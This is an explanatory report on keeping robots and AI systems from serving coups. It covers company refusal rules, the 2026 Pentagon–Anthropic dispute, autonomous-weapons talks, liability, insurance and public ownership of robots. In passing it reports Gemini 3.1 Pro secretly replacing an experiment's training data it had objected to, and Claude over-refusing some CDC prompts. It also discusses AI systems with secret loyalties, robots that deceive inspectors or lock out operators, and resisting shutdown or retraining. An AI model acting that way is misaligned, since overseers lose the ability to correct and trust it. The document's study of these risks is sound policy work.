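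Forethought adds that requiring AI systems to obey the law is not enough, since some steps towards a coup may be legal. It gives the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, which its proposed rules would ban separately. But every extra rule also makes the system less useful to honest operators, and a rule that makes it much less useful is easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

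### What AI companies tell their models to refuse

Some AI companies already publish rules on what their models must refuse to do. In the text that guides its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic prohibits Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to replace the check that soldiers and officials have provided by refusing to take part.

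Under the text, legitimacy depends partly on how somebody gains power, whether they act openly, and whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account. This test handles changes in the law better than a simple duty to obey the law. The Enabling Act was legal in form, but its supporters passed it by intimidation and used it to escape parliamentary control. However, legitimacy is more open to interpretation than law, which gives the model more discretion and its developer more influence over the result.

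OpenAI's rules are more general. In the September 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI ruled out using them for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes, all of which a would-be dictator would need help to carry out.

Either company can rewrite its rules, but publishing them lets people notice a change and object to it. Outsiders can't easily check that training follows the rules, so Forethought wants companies to publish how well their models follow them too. For military systems, it proposes showing the full rules to several trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties, and publishing a redacted version. Specialised models are a particular concern because Anthropic's text covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit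 it. The US military has used a specialised version called Claude Gov.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute, the AI supplier Anthropic insisted on limits that the U.S. government did not want. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

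Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare concerned the machine, because it considered Claude too unreliable given how grave a mistake could be. Its objection to surveillance mainly concerned the operator, since AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department's "all lawful uses" clause in effect called for a system limited only by the law, which would not have solved that problem because it would carry out any surveillance the law had failed to forbid.

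On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, so the case went to two courts.

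On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not first given it a proper chance to respond. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. But no one challenged the evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and Lin found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

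On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law 2–1. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority thought a supplier could be a risk without hostile motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law's definition of risk as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA is an industry group that supported Anthropic in the case, but its article quotes both sides.

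On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. For now, the appeals ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic from purchases covered by this law, while the California ruling blocks the designation under the other law and the wider bans.

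The two courts applied different laws, so their decisions can both stand. But three experienced appeal judges could not agree on what one definition meant, and a law-following robot would often have to answer equally difficult questions in minutes rather than months.

#### Did the limits protect anyone?

Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so an official who secretly broke the contract would have been hard to catch.

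Forethought argues that terms of service are a useful safeguard because a government cannot change them on its own. The dispute only partly supports this, because the department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms but could punish the company and buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that by June it had completed about two-thirds of its switch away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reports.

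Buying robots from several suppliers protects the public against a secret loyalty in one company's robots, but it also lets the government get around another company's open refusal by switching suppliers. The government could not do this with a limit that the law imposed on every supplier.

The department also had a reasonable objection. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company supplying critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a company that could approve or block individual missions would have a good deal of power over the army. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time for exceptions to the two limits. Deciding exceptions in such calls would give the company more power than a fixed limit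 both sides knew about before signing. If the legislature set the limits by law, neither a company nor a defence secretary would have this power.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could require many armies to have a person decide on each attack, which would preserve that person's chance to refuse. Governments would have to enforce the treaty on themselves and one another, and a ruler could stay out, withdraw or cheat.

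In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The treaty restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Jurist reports that most participating governments thought existing laws of war did not suit automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

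The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it raised procedural objections. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the start of the conference. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused on the last day to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

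The members instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. After more than ten years of talks, the experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but the governments that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

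Even a strong agreement under this convention might not prohibit a government from using armed robots against protesters in its own capital. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but excluded riots and other internal disturbances. National policing laws would have to cover those situations, and the government might be able to change them.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much they would do about dangerous operators.

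| Proposal | Dangerous models | Dangerous operators |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Little direct protection |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Little direct protection, especially if a company keeps its best model for itself |
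| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Some protection, since evaluators might notice executives misusing a model |

All three mainly address dangerous models. Evaluations could help with both risks if they tested for secret loyalties as well as skills such as hacking. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering both, because evaluators inside a company could see models that the public never sees. But its liability rule concerns actions that developers did not intend, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

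None of the provisions that Transformer describes would limit how many robots a president may command or require military AI to refuse illegal orders. The regulator would also belong to the executive branch, so a president might pressure it to approve a loyal company's models and block a critic's. The dispute with Anthropic makes this worry plausible. Congress could reduce the danger by letting courts quickly review the regulator's decisions and by requiring the regulator to show its evidence to both parties.

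### One AI project or many?

Some measures against rebellion would make a coup easier. Forethought acknowledges that merging the leading AI developers into a single project could slow the race between them, leave more money for safety, and make it harder to steal a model or for a model to escape. But it would also give a few people exclusive access to the best systems and make the government and army depend on one supplier, whose weaknesses would affect everything they used.

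In a simple model, the right number of projects depends on how well alignment works. Suppose each project independently has a 2% chance of losing control of its systems, and the chance of a coup is 10% divided by the number of projects.

| Projects | At least one loses control | Coup | Sum of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 19% |

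With these invented numbers, two projects are safer than one or ten. If better alignment cut each project's chance of losing control to 0.2%, ten projects would have a combined risk of about 3%, compared with about 10% for a single project. Better alignment would therefore make it safer to spread control widely, which would help prevent coups. The model leaves out races between projects, which could make each project more careless as the number of projects grows.

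Governments can also set different levels of access for different AI abilities. Forethought would share help with planning and strategy widely, since it is useful to many people and dangerous mainly when one group has far more of it. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems, under close monitoring. It would let only a few people use AI to design weapons, with several branches of government overseeing them. Governments can restrict who uses a system without restricting who inspects it, which avoids some of the conflict between containing AI and sharing power.

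The conflict remains for people who want access without supervision. A small company may reasonably fear that a government will use monitoring to favour its rivals, and a government may reasonably fear that an unsupervised company will misuse a dangerous model or lose control of it.

### When refusal turns into rebellion

A robot that refuses a bad order is disobeying its operator. If it also locks the operator out, deceives its inspectors or seizes the pumps to keep the water flowing, it is doing what the guards did in the rebellion scenario. Its reasons may be better, but the people outside the fence have no reliable way to tell.

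The robot could also misunderstand the law, or somebody could feed it false evidence that a lawful order was a crime. A badly aligned robot could use the law as an excuse to pursue goals it already had. Even well-meant refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, which would have been much harder if the model had resisted correction.

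Anthropic's rules for Claude treat it as a conscientious objector. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape human control. Alpha Group's officers acted similarly in Moscow in 1991, when they declined to storm the parliament but did not try to take over the country. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro went beyond objecting in the simulated AI company when it secretly replaced the training data for an experiment it had objected to.

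A robot could also report an illegal order. Forethought proposes that AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Such reporting needs limits too, because a robot that could contact anyone could leak secrets or spread false accusations. It would be safer to choose the recipients in advance, such as a court and a legislative committee, and let them decide what to do.

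Doing nothing is not always a safe way to refuse an order. If an owner tells the robots that run a city's pumps to cut off the water, and they refuse by stopping work, the city still loses its water. For essential jobs, the rules should require a robot to refuse the harmful part of an order, keep the service running and hand control to people who can take over.

The hardest question is whether a robot that refuses an order should still accept being switched off or retrained, since a robot that accepts every correction will also accept a dictator's. Separate rules for shutdown and retraining would help. For example, one authorised person could switch a robot off, but changing what it refuses could require approval from several people whom the operator did not appoint.

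Under these rules, a dictator could switch off every robot that refused an order but would then have to find someone else to carry it out. That would restore much of the protection that human soldiers provide, as long as the dictator had no other robots ready to replace the ones that refused.

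## Ownership, liability and other incentives for operators

A robot owner who doesn't care about outsiders may still avoid hurting them if doing so is expensive. Courts, insurers and customers can make harm more expensive, and governments can give outsiders a share of the robots' profits. These measures require someone to be able to collect the money, but unlike a list of forbidden orders, they don't require anyone to predict every way a robot might do wrong.

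The reservoir company bought design X, which earned it 10 million dollars a year and cost the neighbours 15 million, instead of design Y, which earned 8 million and cost them nothing. Suppose a court makes the company pay a share *s* of the neighbours' losses. X is then worth 10 − 15*s* to the company, and Y is the better buy once

10 − 15*s* < 8, that is, when *s* > 2/15, or about 13%.

The threshold for *s* is the same as it was for goodwill, and it also rises if X becomes more profitable. But a court can impose *s* even on an owner who has no goodwill. An operator that always pays the whole loss will choose the harmful design only when the design's extra profit exceeds the harm.

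### When the operator never gets the bill

In practice, *s* is the chance that the operator has to pay, multiplied by the fraction of the loss it pays when it does.

| Situation | Share *s* | Value of X to the company | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always win and recover everything | 1 | −5 | Y |
| Victims win 30% of the time | 0.3 | 5.5 | Y |
| Victims win 10% of the time | 0.1 | 8.5 | X |
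| The operator controls the courts | 0 | 10 | X |

A shopkeeper near the reservoir may know that trade has fallen without being able to prove that the guards caused it. If victims win only one case in ten, a court could restore the operator's full incentive to prevent harm by awarding ten times the loss. But the court would have to know how often victims win, and a company blamed by mistake would pay ten times the loss for harm it didn't cause. Requiring robots to keep records that victims can inspect would address the difficulty of proof more directly.

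The harm may also be larger than everything the operator owns. Suppose the guards could cause a rare disaster costing 1 billion dollars, and a safety system priced at 3 million dollars a year would cut its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. The system prevents 5 million dollars of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a company with only 50 million dollars to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just 250,000 dollars a year, so it probably won't buy the system.

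*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model to show that people who cannot pay for the accidents they cause take too little care and take up dangerous activities too often, because part of the cost falls on somebody else. Robots could make the problem worse, since a small company can direct a large fleet with few employees and few other assets.

Liability is weakest against a state. Protesters whom the Chinese police have identified with facial recognition are unlikely to win damages. Even where independent courts order a police force to pay, the money usually comes from taxpayers, and the official responsible may lose nothing.

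### Insurance for drillers, and perhaps for robots

Governments can require operators to buy insurance, so that an insurer pays for harm that a poor operator could not. The insurer can also charge careless operators more, but only if it can observe how careful they are. Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance improves care in that case but can weaken it otherwise, because an insured operator then pays the same premium whatever it does.

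In 2001, Texas made insurance compulsory for oil and gas drillers. Some small companies had been able to pollute and then go bankrupt, leaving others with the damage. The new law made them buy cover for damages beyond their own assets, at premiums that reflected their safety records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers, whose own assets had always been at risk, hardly changed. The small companies with the worst records left the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study behind these results, found that most of the small companies' production moved to larger ones with better records.

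That result is encouraging for preventing accidents, but if insurance drives small operators out, a few large companies will control more of the robots, and concentrated control makes a coup easier. An insurer could reduce this effect by charging more for larger fleets as well as for worse safety records.

Insurers of oil wells can also use decades of spills to set their prices, but nobody has a record of robot catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI companies could insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear power companies do, and sell bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens. If one company still could not pay its victims, the others would cover the rest. This would give each company a reason to watch its rivals' safety, but careful companies would also pay for some of the harm careless ones cause.

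*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making developers liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, whether or not they were careless, with a cap on total liability. The cap makes the risk easier to insure but brings *s* back below 1 for the largest disasters. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that insurance may encourage carelessness unless liability depends on whether somebody checked that the system stayed within its limits.

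Insurance mainly covers harm from accidents and rebellion. Insurers generally don't cover harm that a customer intends, so no policy would pay the city if the reservoir's owner ordered the guards to withhold the city's water for ransom.

### What buyers and employees can do

A large customer can refuse to buy dangerous robots. In 1993 President Clinton ordered US federal agencies to buy computers that switched to a low-power mode when idle. The government was the world's largest buyer of computers, and manufacturers soon built the feature into most of the models they sold to everyone else, partly because it was cheap to add. A city could refuse to buy robot guards that record passers-by or that have not passed an audit for secret loyalties, and a supplier might find it simpler to change the whole product line than to make a version for one customer.

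Purchasing conditions work only while the customer wants them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to act against discrimination in hiring, and a year later the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to remove limits. Such conditions therefore protect outsiders much better from a private company than from the government buying its products.

Courts, insurers and customers need to know what an operator is doing, but often only its employees know. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These suits brought in about $2.4 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, which shows that insiders will come forward when they are paid to, but not how much fraud the law prevents. An engineer who discovered that police robots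 secretly obeyed their manufacturer's chief executive could have a strong case, because the federal agency that bought them would not have received what it paid for.

Employees who report misconduct also need protection from dismissal, since few people will risk a career for an uncertain reward. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it took effect only in January 2026. A government can still hide evidence of its own misconduct by classifying it. Rewards that work today may also produce no reports from an automated laboratory run by ten people.

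### Taxing robots or taxing what they do

None of these measures replaces lost wages. In the invented economy, robots cut workers' income from 60 to 40 while owners' income rose to 160. A car factory that did its neighbours no harm could still contribute to the fall in workers' income.

A tax on robots can waste money. Suppose a company can do a job for 90 with a robot or 100 with people. A robot tax of 20 raises the robot's cost to 110, so the company hires people. The job then costs 10 more than necessary, and the government collects nothing from the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend instead taxing the services that robots provide to consumers, such as home cleaning or deliveries. Companies would then still choose the cheapest way to produce those services, and the government would collect revenue either way.

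The people whom the company hired might reasonably reply that their jobs were the purpose of the tax. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that a robot tax can be worth its cost when governments find it hard to compensate workers in other ways, because it encourages inventors to develop tools that make workers more productive rather than machines that replace them. They also found that this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value, because little is left to protect.

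In 2018 South Korea reduced larger companies' tax credit for investment in automation, while most small companies kept theirs. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues treat this as close to a robot tax. *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), a dissertation that contains the study, reports that robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan. Other changes in either country could have contributed to this difference, but installations also fell more in the Korean industries where the reform affected more companies.

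Employment rose at the affected companies, which suggests that the robots had been replacing people. Companies that were short of money cut their investment overall, while others moved theirs to more productive uses. The credit had apparently led companies to buy more automation than made sense, so South Korea could slow automation by withdrawing this subsidy without incurring the full loss in the example above.

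Analysts disagree about whether the United States has such a subsidy to withdraw. The Tax Foundation, a research group, denies that American tax law favours automation, noting that companies can deduct wages in full but historically had to spread deductions for machines over several years. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that the rules favour capital over wages, and notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. They are partly describing different taxes. A company can deduct a worker's pay from its profits, but the worker then owes tax on that pay, and a robot owes no such tax.

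Several American proposals from 2026 would tax AI to help workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan to use technology companies' profits to address job losses. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the Tax Policy Center objects that other businesses use AI to make their own products, so the cost of a token tax would spread through the economy. The center doubts that any narrow AI tax would raise enough money and would rather tax capital income in general more effectively.

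That would be harder if AI systems came to own most of the capital and reinvested the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model this extreme case, in which people live entirely on a tax on the AI's resources. In the simplest version, the best tax rate is

τ = 1 − β,

where β measures how much people value next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% each year and leave the rest to grow, rather as a forester cuts only part of a wood. The AI's own goals make no difference to the rate. The model takes for granted that the government can still collect the tax, though, and an AI system that owned everything and directed the robots might simply decline to pay.

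### A quarter of the robots

A government that owns some of the robots can collect income from them directly, without waiting for tax returns. Suppose a public fund holds a quarter of the robots in the invented economy and pays its share of the 160 to workers. That adds 40 to their 40 in wages, for a total income of 80, a third more than they had before the robots came.

| Share held by the fund | Paid to workers | Workers' total income | Left for other owners |
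|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 5% | 8 | 48 | 152 |
| 25% | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 80 |

American proposals in 2026 covered most of this range. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI suggested donating 1% to 5% of its shares to start a public wealth fund. Even if every robot company gave 5%, workers in the invented economy would be worse off than at the start. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would make large AI companies hand over half their shares. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly in direct payments to the public.

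Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholding partly because it works as insurance. The fund becomes valuable if AI replaces workers and wages fall. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but wages and income tax hold up. A single unexpected seizure of shares would not discourage investment already made, but investors would fear another and build fewer robots. Buying shares with tax revenue avoids this, but the government might overpay. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted in August that American share prices were historically high and that earlier technology booms had often ended in a crash. It added that affected companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional if it became law.

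Government ownership can also give officials the wrong incentives. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns against putting the government in the boardroom. A government that owns half of a robot company loses money when a court makes the company pay its victims or when a competitor takes its customers. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want the state to own shares as insurance against regulation.

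The Sanders bill would give the fund votes and seats on company boards. The fund could use those powers to stop an executive from misusing robots, but a president who controlled the fund's commissioners could also use them to influence every large robot company at once. Non-voting shares would pay the same dividends without giving the government that power, and would leave the existing owners in charge. A country worried about coups as well as poverty might prefer to split the votes among several independent bodies.

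### Alaska's annual payment

Alaska has run a fund of this kind since 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to put a quarter of certain state revenues, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Each year since 1982, residents have received an equal payment. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund was worth $91.9 billion and supplied about two-thirds of the money the state could spend freely.

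This year's payment, reported in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), is less than 1% of the roughly $150,000 that the fund holds for each recipient. In *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, Keithley (2026) calculates that the formula in state law would have produced a payment of about $3,900. Keithley campaigns against the cuts, but nobody disputes that the state has stopped following the formula.

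It stopped in 2016, when falling oil revenue had left the state with a large budget deficit. The legislature approved a transfer of about $1.36 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. The payment fell from $2,052 to $1,022, according to KTOO's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD cuts*. A current senator and two former ones sued. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) because the state constitution forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose. Dividends therefore have to compete with schools and roads in each year's budget.

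The fund has still done much of what its founders wanted. The oil money is invested instead of spent, and everyone gets something. Most of what Alaskans lost in dividends paid for public services they use. But the constitution protects the fund, not the payment, so owning a quarter of the robots through the state would not guarantee workers their 40.

### Shares and promises

Giving shares directly to individuals might be safer, since a governor could not cancel them with a veto. Economists call this universal basic capital. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a similar proposal to put shares in AI companies into "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children.

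Wide ownership can disappear quickly, as it did in Russia. Between 1992 and 1994 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling robot shares would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using them to pay for an operation or a house. Letting people spend the dividends but not sell the shares would be a reasonable compromise.

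Companies can also adopt a windfall clause, which commits them in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profit. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits are unlikely, but a company that does earn them may be rich enough to fight the clause in court.

OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and said that anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. It abandoned the cap when it reorganised in 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares instead, which could be worth a great deal, but the public lost its claim on the largest profits, which the cap was meant to capture. Regulators in two states had to approve the reorganisation, and without them the nonprofit might have got less.

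### Who could stop the payments?

A share certificate has value because courts recognise it and police enforce their decisions. If the police were robots that obeyed the largest shareholders, those shareholders could keep the workers' 40. The workers could not strike effectively or count on anyone to enforce a judgment in their favour. A fund with a 10% chance of being seized each year has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, however good its investments are.

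Alaskans could at least vote on the matter. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and his successor had promised to pay full dividends. Payments have still mostly been below the amount set by the formula, so even voters with influence do not always get what they were promised. People without that influence would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever commanded the robots. Shared ownership is therefore a good answer to low wages, but it protects people from a dictator only if there are also limits on who commands the police and the army.

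### Would powerful people agree to limits?

The people best placed to set those limits are often the people the limits would restrain. They may still have a selfish reason to agree, because none of them can be sure of ending up in charge. For example, a chief executive might help build an army that obeys one person, and someone else might end up commanding it.

Suppose five equally strong groups compete for complete control. Each assigns a value of 100 to winning, 60 to living under limits that bind everyone, and 0 to living under a rival's control. Without limits, each has a 20% chance of winning, so competing has an expected value of 20. All five should prefer the limits, and a group should refuse them only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. If the winner would imprison or kill the losers, so that losing has a value of −100, that threshold rises to 80%.

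South Korea's politicians faced a somewhat similar choice in 1987, when the military-backed government and the opposition negotiated a new constitution. At least three candidates had a real chance of becoming president, and the eventual winner got only about 37% of the vote. The two sides agreed on a single five-year presidential term and a constitutional court. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got in and voted the decree down within hours, helped by soldiers who were slow to carry out their orders, and the court removed Yoon from office the following April. The limits that rivals accepted when they didn't know who would win lasted long enough to stop a president nearly four decades later, though robot soldiers might have kept the legislators out.

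The argument fails when one group expects to win. A company whose AI systems were a year ahead might put its chances at 90% and refuse to accept limits. Overconfidence would have the same effect. If each of the five groups believed it had a 70% chance, all of them would refuse, even though their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Limits are therefore easiest to agree on before anyone has a clear lead, which is a good reason to negotiate them before robot armies exist.

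Fear of cheating can also prevent an agreement that everyone wants. Suppose only two equally matched rivals remain, so an open race is worth 50 to each and the limits are still worth 60. If one thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will cheat without being caught and take control, the limits are worth only 0.8 × 60 = 48 to it, so it will prefer to race. Inspections can help. Suppose undetected cheating always brings victory, while detected cheating leads back to the open race. A rival then gains by cheating unless inspectors catch it more than 80% of the time. Inspectors might detect factories that build thousands of robots that often, but probably not a secret loyalty inside a model.

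Even a successful agreement among powerful people may protect only them. In 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which restrained the king but did little for the unfree peasants who made up much of the population. Five companies might likewise agree that none of them should command every robot, and then divide the robots among themselves. An agreement is more likely to protect outsiders if some of the negotiators still need their votes.
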